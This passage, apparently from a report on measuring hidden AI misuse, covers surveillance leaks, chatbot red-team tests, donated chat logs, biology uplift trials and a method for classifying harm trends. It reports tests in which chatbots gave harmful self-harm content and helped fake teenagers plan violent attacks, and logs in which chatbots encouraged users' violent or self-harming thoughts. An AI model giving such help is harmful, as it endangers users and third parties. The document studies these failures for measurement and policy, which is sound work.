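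The trend is no clearer. Mengesha and colleagues' search of the AI Incident Database found six wrongful arrests for 2022 and between 15 and 71 for 2024. The ACLU lists two for each of those years, so the counts differ even for known cases. Use of the technology has probably spread. A study of 268 American cities found that 20% used it by 2020, and Mengesha and colleagues extrapolate to about 32% of jurisdictions in 2025 (range 25% to 56%). They label the trend in wrongful arrests unclassifiable, which seems right, since more arrests could reflect more use.

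### A leaked bulletin from Xinjiang

When a government itself orders surveillance, its internal auditors have no reason to object, and much of what outsiders know comes from leaks. One of the best-documented examples is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police system in Xinjiang, the region of western China where most Uyghurs live. It combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and official files, and flags people for the police to investigate.

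Human Rights Watch described the platform in 2018, partly from government procurement documents, and in 2019 it reverse-engineered a copy of the app that officers used. That November the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published the China Cables, a set of leaked Chinese government documents. According to one leaked bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 "suspicious" people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the official term for internment camps, and placed another 706 in criminal detention.

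The Chinese embassy in London called the documents fabrications, but the procurement records and the app are separate evidence that the system existed. Unlike the American face-recognition figures, the bulletin also gives a numerator and a denominator from the same system, place and week. About 64% of the people flagged that week went to the camps. The share may have been quite different in other weeks, and multiplying one week's total by 52 would give a poor estimate for the year.

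The leak is strong evidence of mass surveillance, though weaker evidence of how much of it depended on AI. Some of the cameras that fed the platform could recognise faces, but Human Rights Watch found that at least some of the platform's flags seemed to follow simple rules, such as to investigate anyone who drove a car registered to another person.

### Which cases each source favours

| Source | What brings a case to light | What it tends to capture | What it tends to miss |
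|---|---|---|---|
| Search logs | An internal audit or a public-records request | Repeated searches for one car; reasons that officers state openly | Single searches with a plausible reason; agencies that withhold their logs |
| Court files | A complaint, then a prosecutor willing to bring charges | Stalking and threats, where a law clearly applies | Quiet resignations; targets who never find out |
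| Leaked files | An insider with access and a motive | Large official programmes | Programmes with few or loyal staff; what happened after the leak |
| Procurement records | A government that publishes its purchases | What a system is meant to do, and who supplies it | Whether anyone used it, and against whom |

Court files partly reflect differences in state law. Georgia is one of at least eight states where misusing a plate reader is a specific crime, and it accounts for more than a dozen of the stalking cases on the Institute for Justice's list. In Idaho, a sheriff who searched for his wife's car hundreds of times left office without facing charges, and the state's attorney general said such misuse was not a standalone crime there. Flock also began in Georgia, so the state may simply have more cameras, but the locations of prosecutions are still a poor guide to where misuse happens.

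Sources about the same case can fill in each other's gaps. In Braselton, the chief's text messages showed that he was following Bakely, and the logs showed how often. Neither would have been as convincing alone, since the texts mentioned only a lapse and the logs didn't record that she was his former girlfriend.

Logs are much less useful when the institution approves of the surveillance. An auditor who checked the Xinjiang platform for unauthorised searches might have found very few, because the harmful searches were authorised. American protest searches raise a milder version of this problem. Many officers who typed "protest" probably thought they were doing their jobs. Whether those searches count as misuse depends on what the police should be allowed to do, which can't be determined from a log.

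## Test accounts and donated conversations

Police search logs sometimes become public, but a chatbot conversation normally stays between the user and the provider. Outside researchers can still study such conversations before anybody comes to harm, either by posing as users and recording the answers or by asking real users for their chat histories. If each person asks once, the number of harmful answers is

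H = A × f

where A is the number of people who make a harmful request and f is the share who get a harmful answer. Posing as a user gives an estimate of f. Donated histories contain some evidence about A, though much less than their size suggests.

### Posing as teenagers

In August 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate published a test of ChatGPT called *Fake Friend*. Its researchers posed as three 13-year-olds, one each for self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse. Vilcarino (2025) reports that each persona had 20 set prompts and that more than half of 1,200 responses were harmful. CommBox's *Fake friend* gives the exact figure as 638 responses, or 53%, and says the researchers collected the responses by sending the prompts repeatedly through the API, the connection that software developers use. Because the responses didn't come from the teenagers' accounts, the figure can't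 show whether ChatGPT is more careful with a user who claims to be 13.

The 1,200 responses also came from only about 60 prompts, so they are good evidence of how ChatGPT handled those prompts but much weaker evidence of how it would handle 1,200 questions from real teenagers. Because the answers would harm the person asking, they are product failures, not misuse.

A later test by the Center, with CNN, was about harming other people. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that in November and December 2025, researchers used accounts posing as 13-year-old boys to test ten chatbots in 18 scenarios, including school shootings, political assassinations and synagogue bombings. The chatbots gave "actionable assistance" in roughly 75% of responses and discouraged violence in 12%. Desmarais (2026) reports more than 700 responses, but counts nine chatbots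 and nine scenarios. With ten chatbots and 18 scenarios, 700 responses would be about four for each combination, which is a small basis for judging any one combination.

ASIS International reports that Perplexity assisted the supposed attackers in 100% of responses and Meta AI in 97%, while Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time. Only Claude consistently discouraged them, doing so in 76% of responses. Unlike differences in recorded incidents, these differences can't be due to user numbers, because the researchers decided how many requests each chatbot received.

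Repeating a test can also reveal changes between versions of a model. Slides from Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European Union programme, report a comparison of two OpenAI models on self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse. GPT-4 produced harmful content in 43% of responses and the newer GPT-5 in 53%. An incident database could hardly have isolated that difference, because the number of users and the amount of press coverage were changing at the same time.

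The results depend heavily on what the testers ask and what they count as help. Gizmodo thought the violence test looked limited in scope and statistical rigour. The test's prompts contained clues to the user's motives, such as racist remarks, so it measured how chatbots respond when warning signs are visible. Many real offenders hide their purpose, as the malware developer in OpenAI's threat report did, and chatbots may well help them more often. The testers also counted maps of schools as actionable information, though anyone can find one without a chatbot.

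Incident databases sometimes list tests like these, even though nobody was planning an attack.

### From a failure rate to a number of harmful answers

Suppose a test finds that a chatbot gives harmful help 20% of the time. At that rate, 200 people get harmful answers if 1,000 ask, and 200,000 do if a million ask. The test result is the same in both cases because the testers supplied all the requests. Even a real drop in the failure rate doesn't guarantee less harm. If the rate falls to 10% but four times as many people ask, the number of harmful answers doubles.

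People can also ask more than once. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, somebody who tries five times has a 67% chance of getting at least one harmful answer (1 − 0.8⁵). The failure rate per response therefore understates the chance that a determined user will get a harmful answer.

The 75% in the violence test is an average that counts every chatbot equally, however many people use it, so it can differ from the share of people who get harmful answers. If 90% of the people who ask use a chatbot that fails 20% of the time, and the other 10% use one that always fails, the two failure rates average 60%, but only 28% of the people get harmful answers.

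Providers can look for misuse in their own logs, but everyone else has to rely on conversations that users share or lose control of.

### Donated chat histories

One of the most informative studies of donated histories concerns a mild form of rule-breaking, in which some people paid to answer researchers' surveys on the platform Prolific let ChatGPT do part of the work. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) asked 767 people who had donated their ChatGPT histories to an earlier project to share their Prolific records as well. They could match the two for 408 people, all of whom used ChatGPT at least weekly.

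ChatGPT had contributed to 7,100 of the donors' 712,930 submissions, or 1%. That count comes from an AI model's labels, which sometimes differed from the human checker's. But the donors had sent ChatGPT messages during only 1.76% of their submissions, so the true share could hardly be much higher. The count excludes help from other chatbots, although about three quarters of the donors used at least one.

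The histories also provide a rare check on what people admit. Among the donors, 68% had used ChatGPT on at least one submission. In a separate survey of 2,500 Prolific workers, 11% said, when asked directly, that they had ever used AI this way. The estimate was 14% with the list method, which hides individual answers. About 63% of the surveyed workers used ChatGPT weekly. If these weekly users behaved like the donors, at least 43% of everyone surveyed had used AI on a study, three to four times the survey's estimates.

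Forgetting may explain some of that gap. The donors averaged more than 1,700 submissions each, which gave them many chances to use ChatGPT once, and a person can easily forget one occasion. Only 13.5% of the donors had help on 2% or more of their submissions. That share is close to the survey results, so perhaps the survey mostly picked up people who got help regularly. Either way, hiding individual answers made no clear difference, and the histories revealed conduct that neither kind of question did.

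Most of this couldn't be proven to be misuse, because Sehgal and colleagues usually could not see whether a study allowed AI, but they confirmed 61 submissions where the instructions prohibited it. Volunteers will evidently hand over evidence of minor rule-breaking, perhaps more readily when they donate their chats months before anyone asks for their work records. Someone who had asked how to poison a relative is unlikely to donate that chat.

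A few such refusals could greatly lower the measured rate of misuse. Of the 408 workers, 21 accounted for 64% of the submissions with AI help, and without them the overall rate falls from 1% to 0.4%. If serious misuse is equally concentrated, a donation study could recruit nearly everyone and still miss most of it.

Donors differ from other users in more ordinary ways too. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) compares two groups of users of the chatbot service Character.AI, the 237 who shared their logs and those who did not. People were more likely to share if they were single, had used the chatbot for longer or disclosed more to it, and less likely if they had higher well-being. The study corrects for this with a statistical model of who donates, but such a model cannot recover kinds of conversation that nobody donates. Eligibility rules can also exclude people. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026)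 required at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, which would rule out anyone who opened an account for a single criminal purpose.

A large number of conversations can also make these collections look more comprehensive than they are. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) uses 202,590 conversations donated in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria, but they come from 1,252 people. If one user in 100,000 were planning an attack, and such users donated as readily as anyone else, the collection would have about a 1.2% chance of including at least one of them.

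WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, is far larger. Its creators gave people free access to GPT models in return for permission to share what they typed. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) counts about 2.5 million conversations from 1.8 million IP addresses after removing some suspect data, though the later records contain huge unexplained spikes. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) calls WildChat probably the best public dataset of its kind but not a representative one, because heavy users dominate it. Its users also agreed to let strangers read their messages, so a careful offender would have used another service.

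### Logs from people who were harmed

Researchers can instead look for donors who have already had a bad experience. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm. They recruited these people through a survey, a support group and journalists. All 19 people's logs contained signs of delusional thinking, such as the belief that the chatbot was conscious.

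Most of this is harm to the user, but the logs also include threats to others. Moore and colleagues used an AI model to find messages expressing violent thoughts, then checked its 133 results by hand and confirmed 82. The chatbots discouraged violence in only 16.7% of these cases. The paper gives two figures for how often they encouraged or facilitated it, 17% in one place and 33.3% in another. The chatbots did better with the 69 messages about suicide or self-harm, discouraging the user in 56.4% of cases and encouraging or facilitating self-harm in 9.9%.

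Everyone in the study was there because something had gone wrong, so these percentages can't be applied to chatbot users in general. People who expressed the same thoughts, got a sensible answer and calmed down had no reason to join. But the logs cover months of real conversation, while a test account usually follows a short script. Journalists had also confirmed events described in some participants' logs, which a provider reading the same messages often could not do.

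### Conversations published by accident

In the summer of 2025, thousands of private-looking ChatGPT conversations turned up in Google searches. Users had made them shareable, many perhaps without realising that anyone could find them. According to 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google*, a researcher copied almost 100,000, including discussions of confidential contracts. The Irish Times' *Thousands of ChatGPT conversations accessible online despite efforts to erase them* (2025) reports that the investigative site Digital Digging found most of the conversations harmless.

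One exception came from a user who claimed to be a lawyer for an energy company that wanted to move an indigenous community off its land in the Amazon to build a dam. Futurism reports that the user asked how to get the lowest possible price from people who "don't know the monetary value of land". An account of the exchange is now in the AI Incident Database. If the user was genuine, they were misusing the chatbot privately, and the exchange became public because of a sharing setting. But Futurism cautions that the user may have been testing the chatbot, and we can't tell which from the text alone.

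The people in these conversations didn't know that researchers would read them, so they had one less reason to behave well. But they had chosen to create a link, and people planning a crime rarely want to share the plan. Slashdot's *Analyzing 47,000 ChatGPT Conversations Shows Echo Chambers, Sensitive Data* reports that the Washington Post analysed 47,000 of these shared chats and found that people overwhelmingly wanted advice and companionship. That may be true of ChatGPT as a whole, or only of the conversations that people like to share.

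A leak from the operator's servers doesn't depend on users' choices. OECD's *Exposed AI Deepfake Database Raises Human Rights Concerns* (2025) describes how GenNomis, a South Korean image service, left a database unprotected. A security researcher found over 90,000 explicit AI-generated images in it, including deepfakes of celebrities and depictions of minors. Hardly anyone who made such images would have donated them to a study. But the leak covers only one careless company, and a count of images doesn't show how many people made them.

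### Whether the help makes a difference

A harmful answer matters less if the user could have managed without it. For the most dangerous tasks, researchers can't wait to learn from incidents whether AI helped, so they run controlled trials. They give one group of volunteers AI and another only the internet, then compare how well each group does. The improvement due to AI is called *uplift*.

Before these trials, much of the evidence came from testing the models on exam questions. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It was unclear whether a beginner could use such answers to do laboratory work.

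*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helped people with little laboratory experience carry out tasks that represent steps in producing a virus. The 153 volunteers, mostly undergraduates, worked alone for eight weeks in mid-2025. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet only or the internet and leading AI models. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

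The trial had only nine successes in total, so it could not rule out a sizeable effect. The 95% interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times it. People with AI did get further through the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the range still included no effect.

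The result was already becoming outdated when it was published. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' transcripts and notebooks and found that the AI models had often given bad advice on a step done entirely on a computer. The original coding implied that 56 people in the AI group had passed that step, of whom 12 went on to finish the task. The reanalysis found that only 29 had begun the hands-on work with an approach that could succeed. So up to 41% of the people with a workable plan succeeded, compared with the 21% implied by the earlier figures. Lack of manual skill was probably a smaller obstacle than it had seemed, and 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes, so a new trial could well find more uplift.

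*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) recruited 57 novices for eight sets of computer-based biology problems, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares this result with the laboratory trial and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. But the model could answer many of the problems by itself because they were test questions, so part of the gain may simply reflect how well the model does alone.

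Small trials are common in this field. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists several with 30 or fewer people or teams. Developers still use them because an unreleased model has no incident record. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection compared its unreleased model with an existing one, Kimi K3, as a planning aid for novices on a hypothetical biological weapons task. The trial involved no laboratory work and was too small for statistical significance, but Reflection used it as one input in judging how much risk a release would add.

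The effect of uplift also depends on how many people try. If ten people a year attempted something with a 5% chance of success, a 1.4-fold uplift would raise the expected number of successes from 0.5 to 0.7. If nobody tried, the number would stay at zero. Volunteers in a trial attempt the task because researchers asked them to, so the trial doesn't measure how many other people would want to.

Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters predicted a human-caused outbreak would be only about twice as likely if a future version of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift. Their risk estimates moved much closer together after they saw the actual results and one another's forecasts. There are no recorded AI-assisted outbreaks to compare the estimates with, so nobody can tell whether they also became more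 accurate.

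## Combining sources into a risk estimate

Many harms from AI, unlike AI-assisted outbreaks, are already happening. Researchers can combine incident records, surveys and company figures to estimate their scale and whether they are growing faster than AI use. Mengesha and colleagues set out a method for this and tried it on several harms, including investment scams and wrongful arrests, which they left unclassified.

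### From a question to a classification

The analyst first turns a broad worry into a question that specifies four things: a subject, an opportunity for harm, a risk event to count, and a timeframe. "Are chatbots getting more dangerous?" specifies none of these, so the analyst might instead ask, "Among teenagers who use companion chatbots, how many receive instructions for self-harm in a year?" Two analysts who disagree about the answer then at least know that they are counting the same thing.

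The second step is to estimate harm and exposure separately for two periods. Harm is the number of risk events, and exposure is the number of opportunities for one to happen. Dividing harm by exposure in each period and comparing the results shows whether each opportunity has become more dangerous.

Each estimate then gets a tier according to the evidence behind it:

| Tier | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|
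| 1 | Read the number from an authoritative source | Crash reports that companies must file |
| 2 | Combine partial sources | User numbers multiplied by a rate from elsewhere |
| 3 | Ask experts for a plausible range | Specialists' guesses at the number of attempted attacks |
| 4 | Decline to estimate | The experts can't agree, or their range is more than a hundredfold wide |

The result is only as trustworthy as the weakest estimate behind it. In the last step, the two trends together determine the class:

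| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per exposure rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per exposure falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

If the analyst can't establish either trend, the answer is "unclassifiable". Mengesha and colleagues count this as a finding because it shows a government which data are missing.

None of these labels describes the size of a problem. A "mitigating" harm can still injure more people every year if use grows fast enough, as it did in the main example.

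### Chatbots and self-harm

For that example, Mengesha and colleagues asked how many times a year an American seeks support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them. This is a product failure rather than misuse, but the conversations are as private as a request for advice on carrying out an attack.

Incident databases were little help. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, but some of these were safety tests or composite stories. The OECD's monitor yielded only four individual cases across both years.

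Mengesha and colleagues got much further by building on a figure from the provider, OpenAI. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent.

ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and 850 million in December 2025, and roughly 18% of them were in the United States. Scaling up the American figures using ChatGPT's share of web traffic to chatbots gave about 34 million weekly American users of all chatbots at the start of the period and 243 million at the end. Applying the 0.15% rate to those users gave around 51,000 relevant conversations a week at the start and 365,000 at the end. The yearly totals were about 4 million in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

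The researchers then used OpenAI's published comparisons of its models to estimate that about 60% of those conversations went badly until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Failing conversations (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Failing share (harm per exposure) | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

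The last figure is the growth in harm divided by the growth in exposure:

(4 / 2.4) / (12 / 4) ≈ 0.56

The paper prints this division as 3/1.7 instead of 1.7/3, but its answer of 0.55 is right apart from rounding. Harm per conversation fell by a little under half while exposure tripled, so the class is "mitigating".

To allow for error, Mengesha and colleagues assumed that each harm estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of two, and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. A computer then drew many random combinations from those ranges and classified each one. The final weights were 58.6% for mitigating, 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating.

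These weights are more conservative than the simulation results. With the same inputs, about 82% of the draws are mitigating, 14% are escalating and 4% are too flat to call. The method subtracts the escalating share from the mitigating share and distributes only the remaining 68% among the named classes. The 31.6% is therefore mostly a penalty for uncertainty about the direction, not a one-in-three chance that nothing changed.

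The penalty is smaller when the data are better. American companies have to report crashes of self-driving vehicles, and Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. The distance driven rose from about 57 million to 187 million miles over the same period, so crashes per mile fell to 58% of their 2024 level. That is almost the same drop as in the chatbot case, but "mitigating" received 91% because the crash counts were much more certain.

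Yearly totals also hide a reversal in the chatbot estimate. If user numbers grew steadily, the same assumptions imply that failing conversations rose for a year and a half, reaching roughly 650,000 in July 2025, and then fell when OpenAI changed its model. By December there were only about 130,000, close to the level of January 2024. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a reversal within a period.

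The estimate also provides rare evidence of how the share of failures that get recorded changes. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose sixfold while estimated failures rose 1.7 times, so the number of entries per failure more than tripled. Even after that increase, there was only about one entry for every 330,000 failing conversations.

### Stretching one company's figures

Mengesha and colleagues rate their confidence as medium. Some weaknesses in their data matter less than they seem to. They calculated harm by multiplying exposure by a failure rate, so an error in the user numbers or in the 0.15% affects both harm and exposure, and mostly cancels out when harm is divided by exposure. For example, they applied a rate that OpenAI published in October 2025 to conversations from January 2024. *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more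 often and for more kinds of task over time, so the weekly share of users having such conversations may well have been lower in 2024. If it was half as high, there were 2 million relevant conversations that year instead of 4 million, but 60% of them still failed.

The classification therefore depends almost entirely on the failure rates, which come from OpenAI's tests. OpenAI warns that its testers chose examples likely to provoke bad answers and that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. The totals of 2.4 million and 4 million are probably too high, perhaps by a lot. If real conversations failed a tenth as often as the tests, the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000, but harm per exposure would still have fallen to 0.56.

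That holds only if the tests exaggerated every model's failures equally. OpenAI published several measures of improvement on self-harm and suicide, including some in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), and the size of the improvement differs between them.

| Measure | Models compared | Fall in failing responses |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from real traffic | GPT-5, August to October | 65% |
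| Automated test on over 1,000 hard conversations | GPT-5, August to October | 61% (from 23% to 9%) |
| Test for banned content, self-harm intent | GPT-5, August to October | 47% (from 12.6% to 6.7%) |
| Test for banned content, self-harm instructions | GPT-5, August to October | 44% (from 19.5% to 11%) |
| Clinicians' ratings of 630 responses | GPT-4o to October GPT-5 | 52% |
| Assumption of Mengesha and colleagues | GPT-4o to October GPT-5 | 87% (from 60% to 8%) |

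The last two rows cover the same change of model but differ widely. If the clinicians were right and the whole 52% improvement arrived in August, the failure rate would have dropped from 60% to 29%, there would have been about 5 million failing conversations in 2025, and harm per exposure would have fallen only to 0.71. With the same allowances for error, "unclassifiable" becomes the leading class at about 56%, followed by "mitigating" at 33%. In the comparison in the Better Internet for Kids slides, GPT-5 produced more harmful content than GPT-4 on similar topics, which is some evidence against any improvement.

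The estimate also assumes that every other chatbot improved when ChatGPT did. OpenAI's share of use had fallen to around 60% by late 2025, and Google had published no comparable figure for Gemini. If rivals handled 35% of the relevant conversations in 2025 and kept failing in 60% of them, that alone would also raise the ratio to 0.71. Using the clinicians' figure as well would raise it to 0.81.

If OpenAI's rates are right and its share fell from 75% to 65%, rivals' failure rate would have had to climb from, say, 20% to over 80% to reverse the trend. So chatbots probably did become safer per conversation, though nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

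Another provider's figures would help only if they measured the same thing. Anthropic runs its own evaluations of how Claude handles conversations about suicide and self-harm. But Partnership on AI (2026), which develops guidance for AI companies, says the industry has not agreed on how to identify suicidal thoughts or what a chatbot should say in response. Clinicians working for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

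An average over all users can also hide a worsening problem among some of them. Most of the widely reported suicides linked to chatbots involved teenagers, who are drawn to character-based services such as Character.AI, but the estimate does not give separate figures for teenagers or for those services. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers OpenAI's first report on teen use, which came out a year after the 0.15% figure.

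### Cyberattacks on financial firms

Mengesha and colleagues also tried to find out how many financial firms with at least 1,000 employees suffered data breaches in AI-enabled attacks. This question ended up as "unclassifiable", even though breaches can be hard to hide and large financial firms often have a legal duty to disclose them.

The main source was Verizon's annual collection of security incidents. Confirmed breaches in the financial sector rose about 40%, from 927 in the year ending October 2024 to 1,300 in the next. Breaches at firms known to be large fell from 117 to 50. But Verizon didn't know the size of the firm in 648 of the earlier breaches and 892 of the later ones, so large firms could have had anywhere from 117 to 765 of the recorded breaches in the first year and from 50 to 942 in the second.

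No source separated attacks that used AI from those that didn't, so the researchers assumed that practically all sophisticated attacks now use it. This may be reasonable for 2025, but it means their estimate doesn't depend on how much attackers used AI, so any trend they found would have been a trend in breaches generally.

Exposure was even harder to estimate, because the right figure is the number of all attacks, including failed and unnoticed ones. Attackers don't announce their attempts, and firms rarely tell outsiders about attacks that failed. Between 87% and 96% of the incidents at large firms in Verizon's data were confirmed breaches, almost certainly because unsuccessful attacks seldom reach the investigators who supply the data. Mengesha and colleagues could estimate the number of large financial firms (1,500 to 2,500), but that number hardly changes from year to year and doesn't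 measure how many attacks each firm faces.

The harm that happens in private conversations received a classification because OpenAI could see both successful and failed conversations and published a rate. Cyberattacks did not receive one, even though they produce stolen data, ransom demands and legal notices, because outsiders mostly see the successful attacks and don't know the total number of attempts. The estimate for deepfake investment scams failed for the same reason, even though anyone can watch the advertisements.

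### Budgets, safeguards and insurance

Many decisions rely on much cruder evidence than this. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates several AI risks, partly from the OECD monitor's records up to the end of August 2026. For misuse and crime, it cites rapid growth in incidents as evidence that the risk is real, and cites rising incident numbers again when it rates severity. More news coverage of AI would therefore raise both ratings even if misuse had not increased, while surveillance that never reached the news would not affect them.

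*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) quotes counts from Stanford's AI Index of 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, under a heading about accelerating harm. But the growth rate was steady, at about 56% and then 55%. If AI use had tripled between 2024 and 2025, as Mengesha and colleagues estimate sensitive chatbot conversations did, incidents per use would have fallen by about half. The paper presents the rise as a sign that deployment is outpacing safety work, which may be true, but the counts would look the same if safety work were keeping up.

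Attention can also lead people to build safeguards against the wrong threats. Raza (2026), in *The Deepfakes We Missed*, classified 438 papers on deepfake detection from 2017 to 2025. Of the 389 that addressed a specific threat, 276 (71%) concerned video of public figures, and 111 concerned audio, mostly recordings analysed after the event. One paper was about sexual images made by the victim's peers, one was about fakes spread through private messages, and none was about detecting a cloned voice during a call. Raza argues that most of the harm has occurred in these neglected areas, while no deepfake video is known to have decided any major election in 2024.

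Raza's explanation is partly that a fake video of a head of state attracts international coverage, hearings and research funding, while thousands of fake nudes get one line in an annual report. Researchers can also test their detectors on existing public collections of celebrity videos, whereas nobody can lawfully share a collection of child abuse images. The count probably exaggerates the neglect, because Raza's search terms found few papers from security and human–computer interaction conferences. Detection is also the wrong remedy for some of these harms, since proving that a nude is fake does little for a girl whose classmates are passing it round. Still, the search terms cannot account for all of a 276-to-one gap.

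Raza's measures of harm come from complaints, surveys, abuse hotlines and well-known incidents. A research programme guided by them would correct the bias towards famous victims but still neglect people who don't know they are victims.

Insurers need both the frequency of losses and their average size. Suppose public records contain only the worst one in twenty cases of some AI-related loss, and these cost ten times the average. An insurer that took both numbers from the records would estimate total losses at half their true value. If it took the frequency from a good survey and the average cost from the records, its estimate would be ten times the true value. Combining sources can therefore make an estimate worse if the sources cover different cases.

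Company filings don't fill the gap. Allmendinger and colleagues could not tell whether the incidents companies left out had cost them nothing or had caused undisclosed losses. Their comparison also excludes private companies, including OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet, Google's owner.

A risk estimate can go badly wrong when an analyst starts from a famous disaster. Srivastava and Sah split expected loss into the chance of a failure, the chance that the failure causes harm, and the cost of that harm. They recommend dividing a safety budget so that the last dollar spent on preventing failures saves as much as the last dollar spent on containing them. The rule is sensible but needs realistic inputs. Their example is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software release. Working backwards from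 that loss, they put the chance of failure at 98% per release.

That chance applies to a release already known to have failed. If Knight had made 1,000 similar releases and only one had gone wrong, the chance would be 0.1%, and better human oversight in the example would save about $375,000 per release instead of $368 million. The oversight might still be worth buying, but a board would want to know which of the two figures it was looking at.

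People who make such decisions say they want better evidence. Mengesha and colleagues interviewed 42 specialists in AI risk and safety. Those in finance said trends for their own sector would help them justify security spending and could inform insurance. Some in government said even a minimum figure would be useful. In a questionnaire, 42 of 44 respondents said they would use published classifications if they could trust them.

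### Gaps in the International AI Safety Report

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with over 100 expert contributors, finds that harm from AI-enabled scams, blackmail and sexual images is well documented, but that nobody has reliable statistics on how common or severe it is. Most of the evidence comes from incident databases, and experts have reached little consensus on the prevalence of AI-enabled extortion, sabotage or abuse images in schools. The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), also reported that reliable statistics were lacking, and a year of rising incident counts had not provided them.

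For cyberattacks, Bengio and colleagues see strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups use AI, but they can't tell whether it has made attacks more frequent or severe overall. A recorded increase could come from AI, better detection or something unrelated. Their assessment agrees with the verdict of Mengesha and colleagues, and is more useful than a bare "unclassifiable" because it separates whether attackers use AI from how much difference it makes.

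With biological weapons, the difficulty is estimating how likely an attack is from what a model can do. Treaties and security laws restrict realistic experiments, so researchers test people on harmless substitutes, and governments keep some of the relevant data secret. More news coverage or a better incident database would do little to solve this problem.

The chapter on malicious use covers criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons, but not surveillance. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and left out privacy, which the 2025 edition had included. There is a case for this, since number-plate readers are not frontier technology. But a minister who used the report as a guide to AI misuse in general would find no estimate for police surveillance and no statement that one is missing.

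### Risks without recorded incidents

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait.

Raza's account of deepfake research gives a good reason to tie policy to observed harm. Researchers spent years preparing for an election catastrophe that didn't arrive, while people suffered other, known harms with victims and police reports. When a policy targets observed harm, officials can test it by checking whether the number of victims falls. A policy against an event that has never happened can't fail that test, and its supporters can always say that the danger is hidden, so a lack of recorded incidents can't justify every proposed precaution.

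The other side replies that thousands of improper face searches could happen without a single report, so a lack of reports does not show that such misuse is "hypothetical". Using that label also rewards institutions for keeping poor logs, because the abuses they fail to record will seem hypothetical.

A catastrophe such as a mass poisoning would be noticed, although investigators might miss AI's part in it. The absence of reports is therefore good evidence that none has happened, but weak evidence about the future. If such attacks occurred at random at a constant rate, four years without one, roughly the time since ChatGPT's release, would be compatible at the usual 95% level with a true rate as high as one every 16 months. Nobody thinks the rate is that high, but that judgment rests on knowledge of weapons and of the people who want them, and the four years without an attack add little to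 it. The rate is also unlikely to stay constant as models improve.

Each argument is sound in some situations. When most cases become public, as with deepfakes of candidates in a national election, a low count is a good reason to spend less. When few do, officials should pay for a search of the logs before they cut or multiply the budget. For a possible catastrophe, neither a count nor a search of past cases will be enough, and officials have to base the decision on tests of what the models can do and on the consequences of being wrong.

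In 2025, several AI companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. That year's laboratory trial then found no significant benefit to beginners, but a later reanalysis suggested that newer models might help more. The reanalysis weakens any argument from the trial that the companies should have waited for observed harm. Waiting also risks the release of a pathogen, which can't be undone, whereas an unnecessary filter blocks some biologists' legitimate questions only until the company loosens it.

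## Reporting duties and data access that could expose hidden misuse

So far, private misuse has mostly been discovered by luck, through a contract renewal, a careless text message or a leaked file. Governments could instead require the people who hold the records to report what is in them or let outsiders check them. As of December 2026, several laws require AI companies to report serious incidents, but they cover very little of the misuse that only the user sees.

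### The EU's two reporting duties

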